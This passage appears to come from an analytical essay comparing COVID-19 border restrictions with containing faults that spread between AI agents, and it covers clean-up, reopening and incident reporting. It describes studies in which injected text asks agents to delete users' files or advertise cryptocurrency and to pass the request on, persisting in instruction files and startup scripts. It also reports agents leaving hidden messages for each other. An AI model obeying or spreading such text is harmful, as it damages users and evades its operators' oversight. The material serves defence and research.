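Resellers can also make it difficult to block individual users. A company may buy access to a model and build it into a product with thousands of its own users. The developer sees one customer account, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that the people behind it are harder to identify. To block one of them, the developer needs either the reseller's help or an agreement to share data about its users. Otherwise it must either leave the harmful user connected or cut off the whole product.

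Users can also switch to another model. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of them. If those results are right, an attacker who wanted only that code lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline.

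Defenders had more to lose because they were using the models' full abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives objected that the ban had taken the best models away from them. Restricting one model makes more sense when it has a dangerous ability that other models lack, or a fault that users can avoid by switching models.

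### Cutting everyone off at once

Despite these gaps, the operator of a hosted model can end every user's access with one decision. Anthropic could stop serving two models worldwide on the evening it received the directive. No border authority had this kind of power in 2020. Countries needed many separate decisions to restrict travel, and most were still adding measures in the third week of March. Even then, they had to let citizens return home and crews deliver freight.

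A government that is unsure where a virus has spread may hesitate to close every border, partly because arranging exceptions and reopening can take weeks. An AI operator can first suspend a suspicious function for all users, then look for the affected ones and reconnect the rest within the hour. If it can restore service that easily, starting with a broad restriction is often safer than guessing which connections to cut.

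Central control has limits, though, because cloud partners may have to cut some of the connections and an operator can overlook a version of its own model, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove the files and messages its agents have written. If another company's agents read this material, or the operator restarts its own agents before deleting it, the fault can start spreading again.

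## Using the time gained

New Zealand found its first COVID-19 case on 28 February 2020. From 19 March it closed its border to everyone except citizens and permanent residents, and put those who arrived into government-run quarantine. The government also imposed a strict national lockdown. New Zealand had no community transmission for 101 days, from 1 May to 10 August.

The 101 days resulted from both the lockdown, which ended the spread inside the country, and the border measures, which kept new arrivals from restarting it.

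### What New Zealand's border did by itself

Other viruses give a better idea of what the border restrictions contributed. New Zealand kept them for more than two years but had few strict measures inside the country for most of that time. Huang, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the COVID‐19 related border restrictions on influenza*, compared the levels of several common infections during this period with their usual levels in 2015–2019.

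While the border was closed, laboratories detected over 99 per cent less influenza than usual and over 97 per cent less RSV, a virus that is most dangerous to babies and older people. Detections of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, fell by 82 per cent during the lockdown but then rose to 18 per cent above normal while the border was still closed. This is probably because the lockdown had eliminated influenza and RSV but not rhinovirus, which kept spreading inside the closed border.

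Infected travellers kept arriving throughout. Of the 1,376 quarantined travellers with symptoms who were tested for RSV, 47 had it. In April 2021 New Zealand dropped quarantine for people coming from Australia, where RSV was spreading, and about two weeks later New Zealand hospitals began to report RSV patients. Influenza patients reappeared in hospitals five weeks after the border began to reopen in February 2022.

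Like rhinovirus, a fault can keep spreading inside a disconnected group of agents if one harmful file remains in their shared folder.

### Taiwan and three of its neighbours

Taiwan had no local infections for 253 days from 12 April 2020, and finished the year with 799 cases and seven deaths among nearly 24 million people. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* (Tsou, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the government took at least 124 measures between 20 January and 24 February. Contact tracers found dozens to hundreds of close contacts for each case, while tracers in England failed to reach one in eight people who tested positive. Over 99 per cent of the close contacts in Taiwan complied with a 14-day quarantine. The government compensated people who followed the rules and fined those who didn't.

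Tsou and colleagues cite a modelling analysis which found that measures aimed at individual cases, such as tracing and quarantine, would not have controlled Taiwan's epidemic without population-wide measures, such as masks and distancing. They conclude that mandatory measures matter more than voluntary ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the analysis because they class masks and distancing as voluntary.

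*Impact of travel ban implementation on COVID-19 spread* (Gwee, Chua and colleagues, 2021) compared Taiwan with Singapore, Hong Kong and South Korea. The table gives case counts for all four up to 5 April 2020, and also shows local cases as a rate.

| Place | First restriction on travel from China | First restriction on all arrivals | Imported cases | Local cases | Local cases per million people |
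|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 23 January | 21 March | 552 | 757 | 133 |
| Taiwan | 25 January | 18 March | 312 | 51 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 27 January | 19 March | 506 | 385 | 51 |
| South Korea | 4 February | 1 April | 741 | 9,496 | 183 |

Singapore restricted travel from China first, yet had about 60 times as many local cases per person as Taiwan. It was slower than Taiwan to restrict travel from Europe, the main source of imported cases in March, and it admitted far more travellers. South Korea was the slowest of the four, but most of its cases came from an outbreak that began in Daegu in February, which later border restrictions could not undo.

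Taiwan and Hong Kong kept local outbreaks small for weeks while admitting many travellers. Gwee and colleagues conclude that quarantine on arrival is enough to protect a community when combined with strong local control. From mid-February, for example, both places tested patients with severe respiratory symptoms for the virus, which could reveal infections that contact tracers had missed.

The researchers found no consistent relationship between changes in imported cases and changes in local cases after each round of restrictions. They infer that the travel bans did not measurably delay local spread. But good quarantine would produce the same pattern, since isolated travellers infect hardly anyone. The comparison also covers only four places, all of which had experience of SARS or MERS and introduced social distancing around the same time, so it cannot show how many infections the border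 measures prevented.

Taiwan's success against COVID-19 also left it vulnerable, because few people had immunity from past infection. Less than 1 per cent of the population had been vaccinated when the Alpha variant caused a large outbreak in May 2021. Taiwan had more than 14,400 local cases by mid-August. It brought new local cases back to zero with testing, tracing and distancing, and daily trips in Taipei fell by 52 per cent.

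### The United Kingdom's lost month

The United Kingdom also had time to prepare, partly because of the closure of Wuhan. It used that time badly, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". The UK's four governments learned that their test-and-trace system was inadequate for a pandemic but did not take the steps needed to fix it. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that limited testing and weak surveillance hid how far the virus had already spread.

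The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the overall response as "too little, too late" and finds that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Modelling suggests that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown when they imposed it.

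If a travel restriction had delayed the whole UK epidemic by a week and the government had still locked down on 23 March, the outbreak would have been as small as it was a week earlier, and the lockdown might have prevented about as many additional deaths as that estimate. If the government had instead waited for the same number of cases as before, it would have locked down on 30 March, and the same deaths would have happened a week later unless it had used the extra week to improve its response.

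### Screening and quarantine instead of a ban

A government that does not want to ban travel can screen arrivals or quarantine them. Screening is much less disruptive, but it misses many infected people. In Taiwan, airport screening missed 67 per cent of imported cases up to 6 April 2020. Gwee and colleagues report that the travellers it missed infected 19 people, more than a third of Taiwan's local infections at the time.

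In *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), Clifford, Pearson and colleagues modelled screening before departure and after arrival, and estimated that doing both would miss about 42 per cent of infected travellers. They also modelled advice, such as posters telling travellers to isolate and call a doctor if they became ill, and assumed that it reduced the infections each traveller caused by 25 per cent.

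| Infected travellers a week when measures begin | Median delay from screening | Median delay from screening and advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 1 | 4 days | 8 days |
| 10 | 1 day | 2 days |
| 100 | Less than 1 day | Less than 1 day |

Screening catches the same share of travellers in every row, so the delay shrinks only because the measures begin later. The model's formula for when the Nth infected traveller gets through makes this clearer:

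expected day = (1/r) × ln(1 + 7rN/(θA))

Here r is the daily growth rate at the source, A is the number of infected travellers a week when the measures begin, and θ is the share that screening misses (1 if there is no screening). Suppose r is 0.1 and the second infected traveller to get through starts the outbreak. If A is 0.1, screening postpones that arrival from day 27 to day 35, which is close to the delay of nine days or so that the ordinary formula gives. If A is 100, the second traveller arrives within hours with or without screening, so screening gains almost no time.

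The model does not include quarantine. A quarantine that let only one in a hundred infected travellers mix with residents would gain as much time as a 99 per cent travel ban. People could still travel, but quarantine would require rooms, staff and two weeks of each traveller's time. Staff who deal with travellers can still catch the virus and spread it. In January 2022, arriving passengers infected workers at Taiwan's main airport with Omicron, and the variant spread from there into the community.

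### Holding new software packages

Some software developers wait a few days before installing a new version of a package, a practice that resembles quarantine. Some package managers, including pnpm, have a setting that ignores any version younger than a chosen age. If a company waits seven days and somebody discovers malicious code on day two, the registry can remove that version before the company installs it.

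However, waiting to install a package helps only if someone runs or inspects it in the meantime. A traveller with COVID-19 usually develops symptoms or stops being infectious within two weeks, but malicious code stays just as dangerous however long it is left unexamined. If every company waited seven days and nobody checked the package, they would all install the malicious version on the eighth day.

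A hold can also be too short. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz, a compression tool used by many Linux systems. It went unnoticed for about five weeks, until the engineer Andres Freund investigated why logins had become slightly slower. A seven-day hold would have ended before he found it. But long holds also delay security fixes, so a company needs a way to install urgent fixes early.

An AI operator could hold incoming files or tool updates in the same way, but should have somebody examine them during the hold. That person could give them to an isolated agent with no valuable credentials and watch what the agent does.

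### What an AI responder should do first

Cutting connections may buy only a few hours, so a responder should settle the order of work in advance:

1. Save the evidence. Copy logs, messages, stored memory and files to a place the agents cannot change. OpenAI lost its agents' messages when it rebuilt their server in July 2026.
2. Replace credentials. Revoke every password and access key the affected agents could use, and cancel actions they have started but not finished. An attacker with a working key can undo the later steps, so if one is in use, revoke it before the copying is complete.
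3. Clean stored memory and files, including shared folders and any scripts that start automatically.
4. Repair the fault. This may mean returning to an older model, removing a package or closing the route by which the harmful text got in.
5. Warn other operators. Tell them how to recognise the fault and when it began. A short first warning can go out well before the repair is ready. If it includes the harmful text, send that in a form their agents will not read automatically.
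6. Test the repaired system in isolation before reconnecting it.

Cleaning comes before restarting because harmful text can survive in places an agent will read again. *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 preprint by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, studied this with chains of agents that met in pairs and exchanged messages. The harmful text asked each agent to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files, and to pass the request on. Between meetings, the researchers wiped the agents' conversations but kept their files. One of these files, SOUL.md, becomes part of an agent's instructions every time the agent starts, as in OpenClaw.

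In 88 per cent of cases the affected agent had stored the text in SOUL.md, and it then passed it to the next agent 55 per cent of the time. When the text was only in other files, the agent passed it on just 17 per cent of the time, mostly because it never brought the text up. A responder short of time should therefore start with files that feed into an agent's instructions. In a separate experiment with small teams of coding agents, some agents also added commands to a script that runs whenever a terminal opens, and wiping the agents' memory would not have removed those commands.

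### A reset agent can be affected again

Resetting an agent clears its current conversation but leaves its model unchanged, so the same text can affect it again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) includes this in an epidemic model where an agent session can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. Recovery does not give lasting immunity, so a reset session may go straight from recovered back to susceptible. Resets lower R by shortening the time an agent can pass the fault on, but they do not make the agent less likely to pick it up at the next contact.

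This makes it risky to reset agents one at a time while the others keep running. Suppose a reset agent soon hears from two agents that still have the fault, and each contact has a 60 per cent chance of passing it on. The reset agent has only a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of staying clean. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise expect that once much of a network is affected, operators will have to reset most of the affected agents at once to keep the text from returning. The safest approach is to stop every agent, clean them all and only then restart them. This is practical when one company runs every agent but much harder when several do.

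Wu and colleagues also tested how readily an agent continues harmful work that it inherits. They built 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, and used a modified model to write the beginning of a harmful attempt at each one. They then gave four models this history and told them to continue. The models took the prohibited action 0 to 5 per cent of the time on normal versions of the tasks, 10 to 90 per cent when asked for it directly, and 40 to 95 per cent when given the inherited history.

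These results are useful for the last step of the clean-up. A repaired agent that behaves well on ordinary tasks may still fail when it is exposed to the harmful material again, so the test has to include that material. The test also needs enough trials. Wu and colleagues point out that no failures in 20 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 14 per cent. By the same calculation, a responder would need about 300 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

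The responder should also check that agents finish their work safely. When one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received only part of a harmful history, it took no harmful actions in 60 trials, but it also completed none of the tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved. Someone counting only harmful actions could have mistaken this for recovery.

Some evidence supports cancelling an agent's pending actions before it restarts. When given partial histories, another of the models did harm in 6 of the 22 trials where the history included a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where the history stopped earlier. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary this feature separately.

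Operators can also test whether the isolation works. Wu and colleagues started two copies of a widely used coding agent's working environment in separate containers, which many operators would assume could not communicate. They placed a unique marker in one and could read it from the other because both were on the same default network. Disabling the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer. An operator can run the same check in a few minutes.

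Wu and colleagues studied single handovers from one agent to the next, using artificial histories and running each scenario once per condition. They did not observe a fault spreading through a group of agents. They recommend suspending outgoing messages, revoking permissions, and isolating or resetting affected agents, but have not tested how well these measures work.

### A warning in the agents' instructions

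If a reset leaves an agent as vulnerable as before, the responder needs a way to make it more resistant. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions. It warned that some agents carry ideas or goals that try to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass that request on to the next agent.

The harmful texts had spread steadily along chains of unwarned agents, but they stopped spreading when agents were warned. Some warned agents also persuaded the sender to remove the text from its own instructions. The researchers then spent 15 rounds trying to develop texts that could get past the warning, testing more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first agent, and the most successful reached that agent only about 5 per cent of the time.

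This is an impressive result for a paragraph that the researchers did not refine, but the harmful texts all had to tell each agent openly to copy them in order to keep spreading, which is what the warning describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a subtler text, or one that gets an agent to ignore its instructions, might succeed. The invented contact list in the AI Village spread because agents believed it, without any request to pass it on, so a similar warning would probably not have stopped it. Such a warning also would not protect against a malicious package or a stolen credential.

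Evidence from outside the laboratory is also limited. The researchers searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start this kind of spread, but no clear case of a text continuing to pass from agent to agent. In the example they examined most closely, seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, wrote most of the posts, and activity died down when those accounts stopped.

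Adding a warning paragraph to an agent's instructions takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it during the clean-up, before the agents restart. The responder can then test warned copies of the agent with several reworded versions of the harmful text, including some that contain no request to pass it on.

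## Weighing the costs and deciding when to reopen

A border closure imposes costs for as long as it lasts, but its benefit shrinks as more infections start inside the country. Once local spread causes 99 of every 100 new infections, even a perfect closure can directly prevent only the remaining one.

### Comparing imported cases with local ones

In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, Russell, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how many infected travellers each country would receive on an average day in May and September 2020 if it had no travel restrictions. They compared this with the number of people catching the virus inside the country, after adjusting reported cases for undetected infections. They made each estimate with 2019 travel volumes and again with the lower volumes expected in 2020.

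*Travel restrictions must be used in a targeted way to be effective*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, treats imported cases as a major influence on an epidemic if they make up more than 10 per cent of infections. It reports that their effect is usually small below 10 per cent and almost undetectable below 1 per cent.

| Imported cases as a share of infections | May, 2019 travel | May, 2020 travel | September, 2019 travel | September, 2020 travel |
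|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 102 of 136 countries | 74 of 136 | 56 of 162 | 37 of 162 |
| Less than 1% | 4 of 136 | 8 of 136 | 21 of 162 | 44 of 162 |

In May 2020, most countries still had few enough infections for travel to matter. By September, at 2020 travel volumes, imported cases accounted for no more than 10 per cent of infections in 77 per cent of countries, and less than 1 per cent in 27 per cent of them (44 countries). These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range for the last one is 8 to 97 countries.

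Two kinds of country were exceptions. Those with hardly any local cases, such as New Zealand and China in September, still had good reason to control their borders, because a few arrivals could start a new wave. So did countries with an R between 0.95 and 1.05, where a small number of imported cases could determine whether the epidemic grew. Of the 44 countries with the smallest share of imported cases, 22 had an R outside this range, so those 22 were the least likely to benefit from restrictions.

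The study probably overestimates imported cases because it assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as anyone else in their home country, although people with symptoms often stay at home. But it counts only air travel, so it may underestimate the risk in places such as continental Europe, where many people cross borders by road or rail.

### Why it matters whether R is close to 1

Shubin, Brustad and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of cross-border mobility on the COVID-19 epidemic in Nordic countries*, use a second number alongside R. Their multiplication number, M, measures growth from all new infections, including those that arrive through travel, while R measures growth from local spread alone. If p is the share of new infections due to travel, their definitions give:

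M = R / (1 − p)

Suppose travel accounts for 10 per cent of new infections. If R is 0.95, M is about 1.06, so the epidemic grows with the border open and shrinks with it closed. If R is 0.7, the epidemic shrinks either way, and if R is 1.5, it grows either way. Closing the border turns growth into decline only when R is between 1 − p and 1, which in this example is between 0.9 and 1. If travel accounts for 1 per cent of new infections, that range narrows to between 0.99 and 1.

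### Nordic borders in 2020

Shubin and colleagues applied this approach to Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which normally let people move freely between them. The countries had very different epidemics. In April 2020 Sweden had about 20 new infections a day per 10,000 people, compared with about 5 at the start of the month in the other three. They estimated infections from hospital admissions and combined them with data on travel by air, road, rail and ferry. For each month, they simulated what would have happened over the next 50 days if all cross-border travel had stopped on the first day.

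Closing the borders in May or June would have greatly reduced infections in Finland and Norway. A closure in July would still have had a significant effect, but after August the effect would have been minimal. In Sweden, closing the borders would have made little difference at any time.

Shubin and colleagues conclude that travel between countries matters when the destination has few new infections, the source has many, and enough people travel between them. These conditions held in the summer of 2020 because Sweden had far more infections than its neighbours. Between June and August, R was below 1 in Finland and Norway while M was above 1, so their epidemics could grow only because of travel.

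Travel accounted for up to 40 per cent of new infections in Finland that summer, but by the study's figures that was only about 22 infections a day in a country of 5.5 million people. A government could reasonably decide that this was too few to justify closing a border, or that closure was justified because each infection could start a local outbreak. It could also test travellers at the border, which was less disruptive than closing it. Between May and August, travellers from the other Nordic countries were more than 100 times as likely to be infectious as people already in Finland or Norway, so a test at the border was far more likely to find a case than a test elsewhere.

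These simulations probably exaggerate the effect of a closure, because they hold each country's R constant regardless of its case numbers. In practice, people might mix more when infections fall, which would cancel out some of the benefit. The researchers therefore simulated only 50 days at a time.

An AI operator can make the same comparison from its logs. If 200 agents picked up a fault in the past hour and only four got it from outside the company, blocking outside messages would directly prevent 2 per cent of new cases. The operator should then concentrate on stopping spread between its own agents, and can probably restore the outside connections if they are valuable. If four of five new cases came from outside, the operator should keep the block.

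### What the closures cost

Airlines lost a net $137.7 billion in 2020, according to their trade association, IATA (2021), which expected losses to reach $201 billion over the three years to 2022. ICAO estimated that airlines' passenger revenue fell by $370 billion in 2020, and that airports lost a further $115 billion and air traffic services $13 billion. Airlines' net loss was smaller than their fall in revenue partly because they spent less when they flew less. Neither figure measures the cost of the travel restrictions alone, since many people would have stayed at home anyway.

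Passenger planes also carry freight, so cancelling flights can disrupt supplies even when a government exempts goods. *Unintended health and societal consequences of international travel measures*, a review of research, reports that KLM had less cargo capacity after European borders closed in March 2020. It also reports that some people who lived in one European country and worked in another lost their jobs, while others faced long detours and queues at the few crossings that stayed open.

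For many people, the main cost was separation from their families. *A cross-sectional investigation of the mental health and wellbeing among individuals* surveyed people who said Australia's border closure had harmed them. About 81 per cent wanted to be with a family member. Their average distress was very high, whether they were trying to enter Australia, leave it or bring someone else in. Because the survey included only people who reported harm, its results do not show how common such distress was among Australians as a whole.

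These harms are hard to compare with infections prevented, partly because different people bear them. Even without measuring the harm of a missed funeral, a government can recognise that by late 2020 many restrictions were still keeping families apart while preventing few infections.

### South Africa and the Omicron bans

A new variant can make a border restriction useful again. In November 2021 many countries had thousands of local COVID-19 cases but almost none of the Omicron variant, so nearly all their early Omicron cases were linked to travel. Anyone using Russell and colleagues' comparison to judge a travel ban aimed at a new variant should count only cases of that variant.

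South African scientists notified WHO of Omicron on 24 November. Two days later, the Netherlands banned flights from southern Africa, and other countries introduced similar bans around the same time. *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), a statement from the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO), called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It noted that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa, yet had not faced the same treatment.

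The best argument for the bans is that they delayed the spread of Omicron. Wynberg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of South Africa travel restrictions in November 2021*, calculated that the Dutch ban delayed the country's 10,000th Omicron infection by 14 days. Starting the ban two days sooner would have added one day to the delay. If nobody had been able to travel from South Africa through another European airport, the delay would have been 21 days. The calculation assumes a reproduction number (R) of 1.3, and with an R of 2 or more the ban would have had a negligible effect.

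Fourteen days is probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that all imported cases came from South Africa, directly or through another airport. By 2 December, only three of the 25 countries that had reported Omicron were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Iraq had a similar problem with Delta, an earlier variant. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* estimates from virus genomes that Delta entered Iraq about 12 times from southern Asia and 7 times from western Asia, where Iraq's neighbours are. A ban on travel from India could not stop the cases arriving from western Asia.

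Even a short delay can be valuable if a country uses it well. The Migration Policy Institute's *Can Omicron Finally Get the World to Cooperate on Pandemic Mobility Management?* argues that governments could do more with extra time by late 2021 than in early 2020, such as giving booster vaccinations and expanding testing.

### Do travel bans discourage reporting?

After the Omicron bans, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the current system "disincentivises countries from alerting others" (South China Morning Post, *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*). Governments that expect a ban whenever they report a new threat may report later, and the delay could lose the world more time than the ban gains.

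*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested this with meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to Mecca to be vaccinated. The vaccine was expensive, and countries may have feared that reporting cases would lead Saudi officials to single out their pilgrims. In 1996, international agencies began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks.

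After the Saudi requirement, the share of countries reporting any meningitis cases fell by an extra 5 percentage points a year. Once countries could get vaccines by reporting cases, the share rose by about 6 points a year. The fall was largest among countries with little history of meningitis, which could more plausibly deny an outbreak.

The evidence is stronger for the increase than for the fall. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports to account for general changes in reporting, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and the evidence for it weakened, while the increase remained at 6.6 points. But WHO introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis when the vaccine supply began, which may explain part of the increase.

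Other research suggests that fear of the consequences is a barrier to reporting, but not necessarily the biggest. *Concealing Disease* examined outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and found that governments' unwillingness and inability to report both caused delays. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 outbreak investigators. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, more than for any other barrier. Economic and reputational worries also discouraged it. Respondents were volunteers, mostly from lower-middle-income countries, so the ranking may be different elsewhere.

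Limiting bans would therefore not remove every delay, but governments could also make reporting more attractive. International health law has long paired early notification with limits on restrictions that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this arrangement to nineteenth-century efforts to control cholera. Countries must now report serious health events to WHO within 24 hours, according to Think Global Health. A country that restricts travel could support the arrangement by setting an end date for its ban and sending vaccines, tests or money to the country that gave the warning.

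### What an AI restriction costs

The most obvious harm from restricting an AI system is that people lose a service they rely on. A hospital that uses agents to sort patients' messages may have to give the job to nurses who have other urgent work. An operator can reduce this harm by providing an older model or a version without the affected tool.

Users may also move to a less guarded system. A programmer who loses access to a hosted model can download another one, perhaps with its safeguards removed, and the original developer can no longer see what the programmer's agents are doing. If every user has about the same amount of work, the restriction increases total harm when:

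share of users who switch × relative risk of the new system > 1

Suppose 30 per cent of users switch to a system that is four times as likely to cause harm. They then cause 1.2 times as much harm as all users did before the restriction. If only 10 per cent switch, total harm falls by 60 per cent. A developer usually won't know these numbers in advance, but it can ask its largest customers what they would use if the system were withdrawn.

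The third cost, which appears over time, is that companies may become less willing to report incidents. A company that reports one may lose customers, face lawsuits or have a government restrict its product. A competitor that keeps quiet about its own incident avoids all this, at least until somebody finds out. Companies may also look less carefully for faults if finding one creates a duty to report it.

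The comparison with South Africa is limited, however, because South Africa detected a variant that may have emerged elsewhere, while an AI company often has to report a fault in its own product. Regulators can lighten a company's penalty if it reports promptly, without excusing the carelessness that caused the incident. They should be more generous to a company that finds and reports a fault in someone else's system.

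### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

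The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many incidents in which a fault spreads between agents would probably not qualify. The law does exempt incident reports from public records requests, which gives companies one less reason not to file them.

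The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives them two days to make a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

A fault that doubles every hour could reach 10,000 agents well before even the two-day deadline. These rules can help regulators learn from incidents, but they are too slow to contain one. They also require developers to report to public authorities, but not to warn other companies directly. Operators that want a warning within minutes need their own agreements. Ideally, a company that raises the alarm would get help with repairs and be blocked no more widely than the evidence supports.

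### Conditions for reopening

An operator can set the conditions for ending a restriction before it knows exactly what has gone wrong:

1. Responders understand the route by which the fault spread and can reproduce the spread in isolation.
2. They have repaired the fault, and repaired agents resist the harmful material when they meet it again.
3. No new cases have appeared for several generation intervals.
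4. Access returns in stages, each long enough to reveal a problem.
5. A written limit states what will cause the operator to close the connections again.

The first condition is easy to skip when people are impatient to get back to work. OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026 before it understood why agents were leaving messages for each other, and the agents soon had a new message board.

The average generation interval can be misleading for the third condition because some intervals are much longer. WHO waits 42 days before declaring an Ebola outbreak over, which is twice the longest usual incubation period. In the shared-file experiments, one chain of transmission resumed after 23 quiet steps, more than twice the median interval.

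The agents also have to be working during the quiet period, because if the operator has stopped them all, no new cases will appear however many still have the fault. It is safer to let them work in small groups that cannot communicate with each other, so that any remaining fault shows up without spreading widely.

A quiet period is stronger evidence that a fault has stopped spreading when the monitor catches more of the cases. If at least one agent per interval picks up the fault and the monitor catches half of all cases, the chance of seeing nothing for five intervals is about 3 per cent. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and the operator would have to wait 29 intervals to bring it below 5 per cent.

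The Nordic results suggest which connections to restore first. Two groups without the fault can safely reconnect. Two groups that both have many cases gain little from staying apart, although connecting them can make the clean-up harder. Connections from a group with many cases to a group with none should stay closed longest. New Zealand saw this risk with RSV when it stopped quarantining travellers from Australia.

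Access can be restored in stages, starting with the users who would lose most from a longer closure, as when the US government let critical infrastructure organisations return to Mythos first. But a second failure might also harm these users most, so some may prefer to wait.

### A worked example

Suppose a company with 10,000 agents has repaired 160 faulty ones. The generation interval is one hour and R is 2. The agents are working again in 100 separate groups of 100, and keeping the groups apart costs $1,250 an hour. The company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it has missed an affected agent. A second outbreak would cost $100,000, and the monitor catches half of new cases.

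If the fault is still present and reaches at least one new agent each hour, the monitor has at least an even chance of finding it in that hour. Waiting another hour is therefore worth $100,000 multiplied by half the chance that the fault remains.

| Quiet hours so far | Chance the fault remains | Value of waiting another hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $20,000 |
| 2 | 14% | $7,100 |
| 4 | 4% | $2,000 |
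| 5 | 2% | $1,000 |
| 6 | 1% | $500 |

After five hours with no detected cases, another hour of separation is worth less than the $1,250 it costs, so the company should start reconnecting the groups. Better monitoring makes the restriction both shorter and safer. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, by the same calculation the company would keep the groups apart for 15 hours, and there would still be a 12 per cent chance that the fault remained.

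The quiet period cannot reveal a problem that appears only when the groups communicate, such as a harmful file in a folder that none of them could open while they were apart. If the company put the chance of such a problem at 10 per cent, reconnecting everyone at once would have an expected cost of $10,000.

Instead, the company reconnects five groups for three hours, including the groups with the most repaired agents. If one agent picks up the fault at the start, it leads to 14 more cases in that time (2, then 4, then 8), and the chance that the monitor misses all 14 is about 1 in 16,000. Repairing about 15 agents at $500 each would cost $7,500, and there is a 10 per cent chance of needing to do so, so the expected repair cost is $750. Keeping the other groups apart for three hours costs less than $3,750. The total is well below $10,000, so this stage is worthwhile.

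The company also decides beforehand to separate the five groups again as soon as one case is confirmed. The limit is this strict because the monitor misses half of all cases, so one confirmed case probably means at least one more agent has the fault.

The 40 per cent estimate is a guess, but the waiting time is not very sensitive to it. If the company had initially put the chance that the fault remained at 80 per cent, it would have needed eight quiet hours instead of five.
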